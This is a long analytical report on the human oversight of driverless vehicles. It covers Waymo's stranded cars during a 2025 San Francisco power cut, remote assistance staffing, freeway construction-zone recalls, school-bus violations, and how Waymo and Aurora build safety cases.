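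Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area. The fleet had 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which a car could not proceed without outside help. In over 96% of these, the car then drove on by itself, and in the rest, at most 64, someone fetched it. The total includes stops caused by traffic jams and other drivers. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported that Waymo refused to release the number of stops. The company disclosed it three weeks later.

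*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Most reports came between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended rides. An ambulance dispatched at 5:14 p.m. met a disabled Waymo car and arrived 40 minutes late. Another car held up a bus or tram for 41 minutes. At 2:20 p.m., well before the backlog, a Waymo car was in the way of fire crews arriving at the burning substation. The agency thinks its staff missed some incidents because they were busy with the emergency. It also acknowledges that the effects of the cars are hard to separate from those of the power cut.

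Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, for a total of 2 hours and 36 minutes, and spent most of that time on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo apologised and attributed the slow hotline to the same surge in requests, according to the county transportation authority, SFCTA. But the hotline had also failed on 8 June 2025, when dispatchers spent 38 minutes on five calls without getting an effective response.

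### How remote assistance works

Remote assistance starts with a request from the vehicle. In early 2026, seven companies described the process in letters to US Senator Edward Markey. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, compared its remote staff to the dispatchers who advise human truckers.

When the software encounters an ambiguous situation, such as an unusual road closure, it sends a question to the control centre. Waymo's system passes the question to an available worker certified to answer that type. The worker looks at data from the car's cameras and other sensors. Staff at Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, can also see the software's planned actions. Motional's staff can see outside the car but not into the cabin.

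The worker answers the question, approves the software's plan or suggests another path. At Motional, the suggested path might include two lane changes to get around a blocked pick-up area. The software then compares the advice with what the sensors detect, and can reject or delay it. In an example from Waymo's letter, a car waited to follow a suggested route because a cyclist was about to cross it. The worker usually spends only seconds on a request before returning to the pool.

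This gives the worker much less control than a safety driver has. Waymo's assistants do not watch cars that have not sent a request, so they cannot catch a mistake that the software does not detect. In the Tempe crash, a Waymo assistant would have had no request to answer until the software detected a problem.

The companies say that their cars would also refuse dangerous advice. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026) cites a counterexample from an NTSB investigation, in which a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after a remote worker gave it incorrect information. This case shows that the software can fail to catch a remote worker's mistake, though not how often that happens.

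### Remote driving and the effect of delay

A remote driver steers, brakes and accelerates in real time. Shi, Wolf and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles*, distinguish remote driving from remote assistance by how the vehicle processes the person's input. An assistant's answer feeds into the software, which still works out how to move the car, whereas a remote driver works that out in place of the software. Shi and colleagues also describe remote intervention, in which a person releases a waiting car, orders a safe stop or switches off its automated system.

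Hans and Walter (2025) argue in *Remote Assistance or Remote Driving* that remote driving copes better than remote assistance with roadworks and accidents. A remote driver can take over before the car has to stop, and can drive it for miles where lane markings are missing. An assistant, they say, can help only after the car has stopped. They base the comparison on an analysis of a trucking route, not a test, and Hans works for Vay, a company that develops remote driving. Remote driving also needs a better network connection and occupies one worker for as long as the car needs a driver, so it would have been a poor remedy for hundreds of waiting cars.

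Delay matters much more to a remote driver than to a remote assistant. Waymo reports a median one-way delay of 250 milliseconds between its cars and its staff in the Philippines. A car travelling at 30 mph covers 3.4 m while the picture reaches the worker, and another 3.4 m while the command comes back. If the car is stopped and the worker only has to approve its plan, half a second makes little difference. The scene can still change in that time, so the software has to check the advice again.

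Markey's staff treat the companies' differing delays as a safety risk and cite research suggesting that a 300-millisecond delay can make remote driving dangerous. That figure does not apply to remote assistance. In San Francisco, the harmful delay was the wait for a free worker, and a two-minute wait is 480 times as long as a 250-millisecond delay.

If the connection fails altogether, the companies' cars are supposed to reach a safe state by themselves, usually by stopping. Waymo's can keep driving until they find a suitable place to pull over. Losing the connection should therefore not cause a crash, but it can leave a car stopped where nobody can help it remotely.

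The remote driver's display also matters. Kuczma, Tadeja and Nowicki (2026), in *Revisiting Direct Control*, had 18 people remotely drive a car-sized vehicle around an obstacle course in a car park, about 40 m long and 10 m wide. Each person drove it once with camera images, once with a lidar view from above, and once with both, in varying order. People finished faster with the combined display (p = 0.046, just under the usual 0.05 threshold). They rated their workload with it at 34.6 out of 100 and its usability at 77.9 out of 100, both better than for the lidar view alone.

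This is useful evidence for giving remote drivers a view from above as well as video, but it is weak evidence of how well they would drive in traffic. Most participants were students with little or no experience of remote driving. They sat in the same car park as the vehicle, and the video link added at most 25 milliseconds of delay, a tenth of Waymo's delay from the Philippines. The researchers did not measure the total delay, and faster laps are not necessarily safer.

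### What the companies told Congress

Markey began asking about remote staff on 3 February 2026. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reported that Waymo's chief safety officer revealed at a Senate hearing the next day that some of the company's remote staff worked in the Philippines. The table combines the companies' letters with the answers they later gave to Markey's office.

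| Company | Location of remote staff | Can staff drive the vehicle? | One-way delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Texas and Pennsylvania | No | Not disclosed |
| May Mobility | Michigan | No | 100–140 ms, 500 ms at worst |
| Motional | Nevada | No | 300 ms to the worker, 80 ms back |
| Nuro | United States | No | 200 ms |
| Tesla | Texas and California | Yes, at up to 10 mph | Not disclosed |
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines | No, apart from an unused 2 mph tool | 150 ms in the US, 250 ms abroad |
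| Zoox | United States | No | 333 ms at worst |

Tesla described remote driving as a last resort, for moving a car out of a bad position without waiting for someone to reach it. The remote worker can start driving only when the car is stopped or nearly stopped. The 10 mph limit makes a serious crash less likely but does not prevent minor ones, such as the earlier crashes at 8 and about 9 mph while remote workers were driving.

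Waymo's tool is for a car stopped in a lane next to the shoulder of a fast road. A worker can make the car creep forward at 2 mph with the steering held at a fixed angle. Waymo says it has never used remote driving, but a worker who moves a car this way is close to driving it. By February 2026, Waymo had used the tool only in training.

Waymo (2026) reported having about 70 assistants on duty worldwide for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43 cars. About half work in the Philippines, and a team based entirely in the US handles collisions and other complex events. Waymo told Markey in February that it trains the overseas staff in local road rules, and that an outside audit in 2025 had covered its training. In a March report, Markey's office objected that these workers hold Philippine rather than US driving licences.

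None of the seven companies disclosed how often its staff help its vehicles. Waymo considers the raw number unimportant because its software resolves most requests before a worker answers. That is a fair point about ordinary days, but during the power cut some cars had to wait for answers. Philip Koopman, a computer engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, thinks the important question is whether the car and its remote helper are acceptably safe together. In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* (2026), he argues that the industry has wrongly expected to need remote helpers only for a short time.

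### How many workers a fleet needs

The undisclosed rate of requests is what determines how many workers a company needs. If *N* cars each send *r* requests an hour, and a worker spends *s* seconds on each, the average number of busy workers is

*w* = *Nrs* / 3,600.

If each of 1,000 cars sends one request an hour and each request takes 30 seconds to handle, about 8 workers are busy on average. If each car sends ten requests an hour, about 83 workers are busy.

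On an ordinary day, cars run into difficulties at unrelated times. The number of busy workers would vary around 8 but rarely exceed 17, so a pool of 20 would almost always have someone free. A power cut removes this advantage because every car in the area has the same difficulty at once.

Suppose the company has 20 workers when the rate rises to ten requests per car per hour. Together they can answer 2,400 requests an hour, or one per car every 25 minutes. With enough workers, each car would drive for five and a half minutes and then spend half a minute getting an answer. With only 20, it drives for five and a half minutes and then stands still for nineteen and a half, so more than three quarters of the fleet is stationary at any moment.

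The same arithmetic gives a rough estimate for Waymo. If all 829 cars had been in the area at once and each had sent ten 30-second requests an hour, they would have kept 69 workers busy. Two months later, Waymo reported a pool of 70, which also had to serve its other cities. The real figures for that evening may have been quite different, but the example shows how a moderate rise in requests can overwhelm a pool that is usually large enough.

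A company can respond by adding workers, withdrawing cars or reducing the number of requests. Zoox told Markey that it monitors how busy its remote staff are and makes fewer robotaxis available when necessary. Waymo suspended its service nearly an hour after requests surged. It has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dead traffic signals, so that it can act sooner.

Waymo's main remedy was to reduce the number of requests to remote workers. A Waymo director explained in ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026) that staff can now mark a region as having a power cut, so cars there no longer need confirmation at each junction with dark traffic lights. This should work well against the backlog, but it removes a check on the software. Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how often the workers had been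 correcting mistakes, which Waymo has not disclosed.

The remedy also addresses only power cuts. An earthquake could damage roads and phone networks as well as traffic lights. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Koopman said regulators should demand proof that companies can handle an earthquake. San Francisco has asked the state to require companies to have emergency plans that grow with their fleets and to test those plans in exercises. KQED reported that the city had another traffic breakdown on 4 July 2026 and that its mayor called for tighter state rules.

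### When stopping is not safe

Remote assistance and the minimal risk condition both rely on the assumption that a stationary car is fairly safe while it waits. A car waiting for an answer at a dark junction may not formally be in a minimal risk condition, because it has not abandoned its trip, but it blocks the road just as much.

*When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) collects eleven published reports of driverless vehicles causing problems around people, mostly by stopping. In 2023 about ten robotaxis stopped together in the narrow streets of San Francisco's North Beach and could not clear the road. During a storm in Austin, several cars partly blocked traffic where they pulled over, including on a ramp. In 2026 a car in Austin obstructed an ambulance crew heading to a mass shooting. The cases come from news reports and public hearings, so they show the kinds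 of harm that stopping can do but not how common those harms are.

Tandon and colleagues propose that cars should learn to follow people with authority on the road, such as a police officer waving traffic through. This would have helped on 20 December, when police directed traffic at some junctions. One system they cite recognised traffic controllers' gestures almost 97% of the time, in about 0.6 seconds, under controlled conditions. An error rate of about 3% is high for a car deciding whether to enter a junction. The car must also judge whether the person has authority, and the researchers want its software to estimate how certain it is of that before obeying. They also recommend spoken instructions, digital maps of roadworks, and better remote assistance and remote driving.

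A simple comparison shows how a shortage of staff undermines the case for stopping. Let *m* be the expected harm if the car drives on, *b* the expected harm from each minute that it blocks the road, and *T* the number of minutes it waits. Stopping is the safer choice only if

*m* > *bT*.

A ten-second wait may easily pass this test at a junction where a wait of nineteen and a half minutes fails it, because the longer wait does 117 times as much harm if harm is proportional to time. The harm probably grows faster than that, since stationary cars hold up the vehicles sent to move them. A car's software cannot make this comparison properly without an estimate of how long the answer will take.

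Getting a stopped car moving again has risks of its own. Kröger and Brettin (2026), in *Automated vehicles*, studied how a privately owned automated car should leave a minimal risk condition. They listed nearly 30 reasons such a car might stop, including sensor faults, lost connections, flash ice and passengers who interfere. For five of these reasons, groups of up to eight experts used a series of yes-or-no questions to work through what could happen next.

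European rules let a fully automated car leave this state only after its own checks or a human operator confirm that the cause is gone. Kröger and Brettin found no rules for removing a car whose fault persists, and little guidance on one that has lost only some of its equipment. An operator may have to choose between leaving a car in a motorway lane and moving it to the shoulder with a fault that could make it swerve. The connection might also fail during the move. Kröger and Brettin conclude that operators will sometimes face two unacceptable options, and that mistakes are likely. Their conclusions rest on expert judgement, not measured risks, and they do not cover robotaxi fleets, in which many cars may need help at once.

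Better backup systems and self-checks would reduce the number of stops, and a damaged car could sometimes still reach a safer place. Kröger and Brettin also suggest narrowing the operating domain so that a car does not drive where an emergency stop would leave it at unacceptable risk, even if it can normally drive there well. In San Francisco, this could have meant withdrawing the cars soon after the traffic lights began to fail at noon, while most were still crossing the dark junctions without difficulty.

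## Waymo on closed freeways: police, regulators and recalls

In 2026 Waymo twice took its driverless taxis off freeways because they had driven into lanes closed for roadworks. The second time, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) had already barred them from the state's freeways. Passengers and police officers could sometimes see that a car was making a mistake but had few ways to correct it. Waymo and the DMV could stop the whole fleet, but only after learning of the problem.

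### From the spring entries to the June recall

Waymo opened its freeway service in November 2025, at first only in Phoenix, Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), filed with the federal regulator NHTSA, lists cases of its cars entering freeway construction zones, beginning in April. In Phoenix, cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones once on 11 April and five times on 19 April. On 18 May, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between the cones from an open lane into lanes where construction was under way.

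Waymo gave two causes for the May entries. The software sometimes failed to recognise a construction zone, and it sometimes gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. In the second case, a car could detect the cones and still drive between them to avoid a hazard it ranked as worse.

Elliot Slade and his fiancée were riding home to San Francisco in May when their Waymo robotaxi drove through a construction zone. He saw construction signs, lights and distant police, and said the car sped up. Police chased it, and it eventually left the freeway for a residential neighbourhood, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

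A Waymo safety committee met the day after the Bay Area entries and restricted freeway driving. On 8 June a more senior board decided to recall 3,871 cars. Waymo owns all the cars and the remedy was mainly new software, so nobody had to bring one to a garage. Waymo began installing the update on 16 June. It was meant to recognise construction zones better, rank them above other hazards, and slow the car when it might be inside one. Waymo also changed its procedures to keep cars out of planned closures and to let remote staff do more to help cars that entered one.

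Waymo began resuming freeway driving on 25 June. *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) dates the return to late July, possibly because passengers could not take freeway rides until then.

### New entries and a police traffic break

The cars soon entered closed lanes again. According to Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, Waymo's next federal filing on the subject listed eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. The last three probably involved the cars that entered a closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, although Potter (2026), in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, dates that incident to 5 November.

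The two filings list 13 entries over 38 days in spring and 11 over 40 days in autumn. By autumn the fleet had grown and freeway service had spread to Austin, so the rate per mile may have fallen, but the June remedy had not solved the problem.

On 6 November another car tried to pass a traffic break on Interstate 280 in San Francisco. In a traffic break, Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, patrol cars with their lights on weave slowly across all the lanes to hold traffic back, usually so that someone can clear the road ahead. Hogan had never heard of traffic breaks before moving to California, but when he first encountered one he slowed down and stayed behind the police.

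The Waymo car edged towards an opening near the patrol cars and hesitated, according to Potter's *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well*. Rivers reports that it briefly drove onto the shoulder. After an officer steered a patrol car into its path, it stayed back with the other traffic. According to Police1's *Driverless Waymo tries to pass CHP traffic break*, the California Highway Patrol confirmed that several officers had used their vehicles to block the car and said the agency had not communicated with Waymo about the incident.

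The officers succeeded because they could physically get in the way. This override is crude because it puts a police car in front of a moving vehicle and depends on that vehicle's collision avoidance. It would also be harder for an officer working alone. Hogan has seen one patrol car control six lanes, but that works only if nobody tries to get past.

### California's order and Waymo's defence

On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on any California freeway, and announced the order six days later. It said the cars posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering construction zones where people were working. It added that the latest incidents had occurred despite earlier restrictions and the corrective measures that followed the May entries.

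The order will stand until Waymo provides evidence that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations in their operating domain. Waymo also paused freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where the DMV has no authority. It kept testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel and continued its service on city streets, which provides more than half a million trips a week.

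Waymo replied that the Route 101 entries had involved no collisions or injuries, and it reported none in any of the autumn's closed-lane incidents. It called the episodes "largely isolated incidents", according to Potter. Waymo also cites its own analysis of its overall record, which found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers have.

The absence of harm is real evidence, but there isn't much of it. If each entry has a probability *p* of causing a collision, then 11 entries pass without one with probability

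(1 − *p*)¹¹.

Even if *p* were as high as 0.24, this would happen about one time in 20. A car that has strayed into a closed lane can still brake for a worker it detects, so the true risk may be far lower. But at 55 mph it needs about 43 m to stop when braking at 7 m/s², so however good its sensors are, it could not stop in time for a worker who steps out from behind a parked truck 20 m ahead.

Waymo's overall crash record does not settle the matter either, because it covers all the company's driving, and freeway construction zones are presumably a tiny part of that. The cars could pose a high risk to road workers without changing the overall record much. The DMV's strongest argument is that Waymo had already tried to fix this problem.

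The DMV has not announced how much evidence it wants, and a simple calculation shows why the amount matters. Cars that run the same software tend to make the same mistake at the same closure, so the 13 entries in spring fell on only three dates. If such dates occur at random, at a steady rate of three every 38 days, the chance of a clean 38 days is

e⁻³ ≈ 0.05.

Five or six weeks without an incident, with as much freeway driving as before, would therefore be fairly good evidence that a new remedy had helped. A smaller test fleet would need longer. The result would still apply only to the kinds of closure the cars had encountered. The June software may have passed such a test, since Waymo's autumn count starts more than three months after freeway driving resumed.

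Waymo filed two recalls with NHTSA on 19 November, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. Each covers 4,488 cars, apparently the whole driverless fleet. Waymo described both recalls as voluntary and as "standard steps" in its approach to safety, according to Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*. On 30 November Waymo was still working on a permanent remedy for the closed-lane recall and was keeping the cars off freeways in the meantime.

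### When an officer directs traffic by hand

The other recall concerns junctions where police or other emergency staff direct traffic by hand. It followed a collision on 8 May 2026, which AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* describes based on the federal filing. A Waymo car stopped at an officer's signal. Passing traffic then briefly hid the officer from the car's sensors. The junction looked clear, so the car moved forward and collided with a vehicle that emerged from behind a large obstruction.

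The car had correctly interpreted the officer's signal, so better gesture recognition alone would not have prevented the crash. It apparently stopped following the command once its sensors could no longer detect the officer. Uber's software in Tempe lost information in a similar way, discarding Elaine Herzberg's earlier positions each time it reclassified her.

The software also has to decide when a remembered signal expires. A car that waits until an officer waves it on may block the junction after the officer has left. If the command lapses after a set time, the car may move while the officer still wants it to wait. Hogan also asks what should happen when someone other than a police officer is directing traffic and waves the car through a red light. The safest rule is probably to wait for a while after losing sight of the officer and then ask a remote assistant, if one is free and can see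 enough to answer.

Waymo began sending out an update in mid-September and finished on 6 November, almost six months after the collision. It filed the recall 13 days later. AutoSpies attributes the late filing partly to discussions between Waymo and NHTSA about how robotaxis should handle manual traffic control.

### School buses and a disputed fix

NHTSA was already examining whether an earlier Waymo recall had worked. In much of the United States, drivers must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm, because children may be crossing. In autumn 2025, Waymo cars repeatedly stopped or slowed for such buses, then drove on too early.

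Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces the behaviour to a feature meant to stop cars blocking public buses and other priority vehicles. A software release in August 2025 changed how the cars predicted other road users' actions. The software could then classify a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, or another priority vehicle, and make it drive on to clear the way. As in the May freeway entries, the software put a sensible aim, in this case clearing the way, ahead of a more important one, waiting for the school bus.

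Waymo updated the cars between 5 and 17 November 2025 and filed a recall for 3,067 of them on 10 December. It knew of 12 citations related to the behaviour and no collisions. The school district in Austin, Texas, had documented 19 violations and asked Waymo to stop driving while children were travelling to and from school. In the email *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), NHTSA asked whether the company had done so or planned to. According to CBT News, the district said Waymo had refused. The district could report violations and appeal to the company, but it had no permit that it could restrict.

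The violations continued. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of one in Austin on 12 January 2026, the case mentioned earlier. The empty car stopped for a bus and sent remote assistance a query about whether it was a school bus with active signals. A worker in Novi, Michigan, wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. Five human drivers also passed the bus while it was loading.

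In this case the software stopped the car correctly, and a person then made the mistake. The November update was aimed at cars that moved on without human input, so it could have worked as intended and still not prevented this violation. A better safeguard would have been for the software to reject the person's answer, since nobody was in the car and waiting would have done little harm.

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, a review of whether a remedy was adequate, covering 2,895 Waymo cars. Most of the incidents the agency had identified came after Waymo finished the recall update, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo said it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026.

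Most of the incidents came after the update, which proves that violations continued but not that the update failed. Suppose the defect had lasted two months before the update and NHTSA had then counted incidents over six months of school. An update that cut the monthly rate by 60% would still leave 55% of all the incidents in the later period. Waymo's figure is also limited because it includes the summer holidays and counts citations rather than violations. The query should be able to produce better evidence by comparing rates and separating software errors from wrong answers by remote staff.

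### Who could control the cars

The table compares the ways in which people tried to control Waymo's cars, or could have done so.

| Person or body | Means | Speed | How well it worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passenger | Request to pull over | Depends on when the software finds a place to stop | No control over the car's lane or speed |
| Officers on a freeway | Patrol vehicles in the car's path | Seconds | Held the car back on I-280, at some risk |
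| Officer at a junction | Hand signal | Seconds | The car stopped, then moved when it lost sight of the officer |
| Remote assistant | Answer to a question from the car | Usually seconds | A wrong answer sent a car past a school bus |
| Waymo | Removing freeways from the operating domain | One day after the entries of 18 May; weeks in autumn | Kept driverless cars away from freeway work zones |
| California DMV | Restriction on permits | Two days after the entries of 9 November | Ended driverless freeway driving in the state |

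By the ICRC's three conditions, Slade was aware of the danger but could do very little about it. A Waymo passenger can ask the car to pull over, but the software decides where, and stopping among construction vehicles might have been worse than driving on. Remote staff could have advised the car if it had requested help, but a car that does not recognise a construction zone has nothing to trigger a request.

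Waymo's own control over the fleet was the most effective when the company used it quickly. In May it restricted freeway driving within a day of seven entries, but in autumn it kept offering freeway rides through eight entries in five weeks. The autumn entries may have looked more like separate mistakes because they were spread out, but a company with all the data is better placed than anyone else to notice a pattern.

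The DMV acted 41 days after the start of the period Waymo counted, though only two days after the last three entries. Its order applied to every freeway in California, with or without roadworks, and moved trips onto city streets, which could make some of them longer. A narrower restriction would have been hard to draw up because neither Waymo nor the DMV could yet rely on the cars to recognise a closure.

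Federal recalls worked more slowly. Waymo finished updating the cars before it filed the school bus and hand-signal recalls, and it restricted freeway driving before it filed the June recall. The filings did not stop any cars, but they put the causes and dates on the public record, and the school bus recall gave NHTSA a specific remedy to check.

The California DMV adopted rules in April 2026 to help police officers and firefighters intervene faster. Companies must maintain a two-way communication link with first responders, respond to their calls within 30 seconds, and update first-responder plans every year. The emergency-response provisions took effect on 1 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Autonomous vehicle regulations establishing oversight and enforcement requirements*.

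Thirty seconds would be far shorter than the 53 minutes that one dispatcher's call to Waymo lasted during the power cut of December 2025, and it should be fast enough for a car parked across a fire station's exit. But a car at 65 mph travels about 870 m in 30 seconds, and an officer weaving across a freeway to hold back traffic can hardly make a phone call first.

Local emergency officials can also order driverless cars out of an area. The company must instruct its fleet within two minutes, but that deadline does not apply to the cars' departure. The California DMV explained that the final wording follows a state law requiring manufacturers to direct their vehicles to leave or avoid the area. If cars violate the restriction, the DMV may restrict or suspend the company's permits.

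Such an order suits a large fire or an armed standoff, like the one a Waymo car drove through in Los Angeles in December 2025. It is much less useful during a traffic break, because the closed stretch of road moves with the patrol cars and may exist for only a few minutes. Roadworks usually last longer, and crews plan many of them in advance, so reliably sending closure data to the companies would probably help more than an emergency order.

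Police citations for moving violations are formally called Notices of AV Noncompliance. The DMV intends them to make violations more visible, and several notices about the same behaviour could alert the department to a pattern within days. But an officer has to be there to see the violation. When a car enters an empty work zone at night, the only record may be in Waymo's own data.

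## How Waymo and Aurora argue that their vehicles are safe enough

Before its driverless cars carried passengers on freeways, Waymo reviewed whether they were safe enough to drive there and concluded that they were. According to Waymo's *Safe to Deploy*, the company does the same kind of review before every major change, such as an important software update, a new city or a new type of vehicle. Aurora does much the same for its driverless trucks, and in both companies' vehicles nobody on board can correct a mistake that the reviewers miss.

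Waymo and Aurora both aim for an absence of unreasonable risk. Under the vehicle standard ISO 26262, a risk is unreasonable if it is unacceptable "according to valid societal moral concepts", which does not translate into a number of crashes per million miles. Each company therefore has to decide how much risk is acceptable and then argue, in a safety case, that its vehicles stay below that level.

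### How a safety case works

*Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023), which describes Waymo's method, traces safety cases to older industries that had to demonstrate their safety, often after a disaster. Britain, for example, began to require safety cases from offshore oil operators after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988.

A safety case starts with a claim about the whole system, such as "this car is acceptably safe to carry passengers in Austin without a driver". That claim is too broad to test directly, so engineers split it into smaller and smaller sub-claims until a test result, an analysis or a company record can support each one. They also state the context for these claims, because a test on dry streets is poor evidence of safety in snow.

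The engineers then look for defeaters, which are reasons why a claim might be false despite the evidence for it. Sometimes the evidence is weak, for example because every officer in the tests wore the same uniform. The main claim can also be false even when every sub-claim is true, because the engineers left out a sub-claim it needed.

For example, the main claim of a small safety case could be that the car obeys an officer directing traffic at a junction.

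| Sub-claim | Possible evidence | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
| The car recognises that someone is directing traffic | Track tests and recorded street scenes | The officer is in plain clothes |
| It interprets the signal correctly | Error rates for each gesture, by day and by night | Two officers are signalling to different lanes |
| It stops when told to | Braking tests from a range of speeds | The officer signals too late for the car to stop |

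CleanTechnica's *Waymo Leads the Way Again with 1st First Responder Program* (2024) quotes Waymo as saying that TÜV SÜD, a German testing and certification company, took part in closed-course tests of whether Waymo's cars could recognise officers' instructions.

In the collision of 8 May 2026 that led to one of the November recalls, all three sub-claims held. TecnoAndroid's *Waymo, doppio richiamo per 4.488 robotaxi*, an Italian account of the recall filing, reports that the car stopped completely at the line and moved off only after passing traffic hid the officer. The argument needed a fourth sub-claim, that the car keeps obeying the officer until the officer releases it or stops directing traffic. Tests of gesture recognition cannot support that sub-claim.

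Even a complete argument holds less often than any one of its sub-claims. If each of the three sub-claims in the table holds in 99% of encounters, and they fail independently, all three hold in about 97%. If the car also fails to retain one signal in ten, it obeys the officer in only about 87% of encounters.

Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026), a copy of a report that Waymo filed in May, seems to describe the same collision. The copy omits the day, so the match is based on the month and the circumstances. Police were directing traffic at a junction in Austin, and an officer sent another car into it. That car struck the front corner of the Waymo, which was travelling at 8 mph, according to Waymo. Nobody reported an injury, but both cars needed towing.

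Waymo marked the crash as inside its operating domain, so the safety case has to cover the conditions in which it happened. But the narrative does not mention that an officer had told the Waymo to stop, or that traffic had hidden the officer. A reader in May could tell that a car had crashed at a junction under police control, but not which part of the safety case had failed.

### What UL 4600 requires

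UL 4600 is a voluntary standard for vehicles and other products that operate without human supervision. The standards organisation UL first published it in 2020, and its principal author was Philip Koopman, the Carnegie Mellon engineer who has criticised the industry's reliance on remote helpers. Under the standard's definition, the argument in a safety case must be "compelling, comprehensible, and valid" for a given use and setting, so people who didn't write it must be able to follow it.

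The standard lists topics and known pitfalls, and a company must address each one or explain why it does not apply. Someone independent of the developers must assess the result, though that person may work for the same company. The standard sets no maximum crash rate and no driving test that a vehicle must pass.

The company also has to choose safety performance indicators, which are measurements taken during service to detect when a claim no longer holds. In the officer example, a suitable indicator would be the number of times per thousand encounters that a car moves before the officer releases it. One such event would be enough reason for engineers to review the argument.

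Two companies could both satisfy UL 4600 while one had a much higher crash rate than the other. The standard makes it easier to check a company's reasoning, but the company still chooses the level of risk it will accept.

### Waymo's twelve criteria

In *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025) describe how Waymo decides whether to release a new version of its system. They all worked for Waymo. Reviewers judge each version against twelve criteria, which are also the main branches of the company's safety case. In the safety case, Waymo mainly argues that this method of approving releases is reliable.

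The criteria fall roughly into three groups. The grouping in this table is not Waymo's own.

| Group | Criterion | What reviewers examine |
|---|---|---|
| Design | System safety | Hazards from faults, design gaps and foreseeable misuse |
| Design | Cybersecurity | How easily an attacker could succeed, and how much harm would follow |
| Design | Verification and validation | Whether the system passes the tests for each requirement |
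| Driving | Collision avoidance | Responses to dangerous actions by other road users, compared with a benchmark such as a model of an attentive human driver |
| Driving | Predicted collision risk | Expected collisions per million miles, compared with human drivers |
| Driving | Impeded progress | Improper stops, slow driving and stranded cars |
| Driving | Rules of the road | Compliance with traffic law in tests and in service |
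| Driving | Vulnerable road users | Behaviour near pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists |
| Driving | High severity | Situations that could cause serious injury |
| Handling problems | Conservative severity estimates | Software bugs, rated by the worst harm they could plausibly cause |
| Handling problems | Risk management | Missing or inadequate requirements, and how quickly staff resolve them |
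| Handling problems | Field safety | Problems that appear once the cars are in service |

To predict collision risk, Waymo estimates how often the new version will crash at each level of severity and compares the result with human crash rates, adjusted to make the comparison fair. A new version hasn't driven enough for its real collisions to give a reliable estimate, so engineers add simulated ones. They calculate how collisions and near misses from testing and earlier service might have ended under other conditions, such as with the new software in control. Reviewers then consider how confident they are in the comparison, whether the new version is worse than the last, and how it behaves in particular kinds of encounter.

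Companies need to look at particular encounters because an average can hide a serious weakness. Suppose that one mile in 10,000 runs through a certain kind of roadworks, and that the car is 100 times as likely to crash there as elsewhere. Its overall crash rate rises by only about 1%, too little to notice in the total. Favarò and colleagues recognise this limitation and argue that a company needs both overall statistics and evidence about how its vehicles behave in single events.

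The criterion for impeded progress covers problems like those Waymo's cars caused in the San Francisco power cut. Waymo compares the predicted frequency and length of improper stops with target rates. It separately considers stops near fast roads, delays to other vehicles, cars that staff must fetch, and collisions that the stops might cause. The targets depend partly on the size of the deployment, which is sensible because a city that can cope with five stranded cars may not be able to cope with fifty.

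An average rate can still be misleading when many cars stop together. During the power cut, Waymo's fleet had 1,593 long stops in one afternoon and evening, which delayed an ambulance and tied up emergency dispatchers. The same number spread evenly over a year would have been four or five a day and might have gone largely unnoticed. A target for impeded progress therefore needs to limit how many cars are stuck at once, as well as the average rate.

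Under Waymo's field safety criterion, staff monitor the cars in service for risks that the company has not already accepted. They can immediately suspend all or part of the service if a problem is serious enough. This power is the closest thing to an override in Waymo's criteria. The company used it in May 2026, when it restricted freeway driving a day after seven cars entered a construction zone.

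Waymo does not publish the numbers that a version must reach. Its high-severity criterion, for example, is written with "X%" in place of a threshold. Favarò and colleagues explain that industry and regulators first need to agree on what to measure, and they cite other papers for examples of how Waymo sets some of its targets. The need for agreement is a fair reason not to propose an industry-wide limit, but it does not explain why Waymo keeps its own limits private. Without those limits, outsiders can judge whether Waymo's criteria are sensible, but not how well a version must perform to meet them.

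The paper also warns that meeting the criteria is not enough to show that a vehicle is safe. Each criterion depends on procedures, staff and software tools that the paper does not describe. A company that adopted the criteria without these could report satisfactory results on all twelve even if its vehicle were unsafe.

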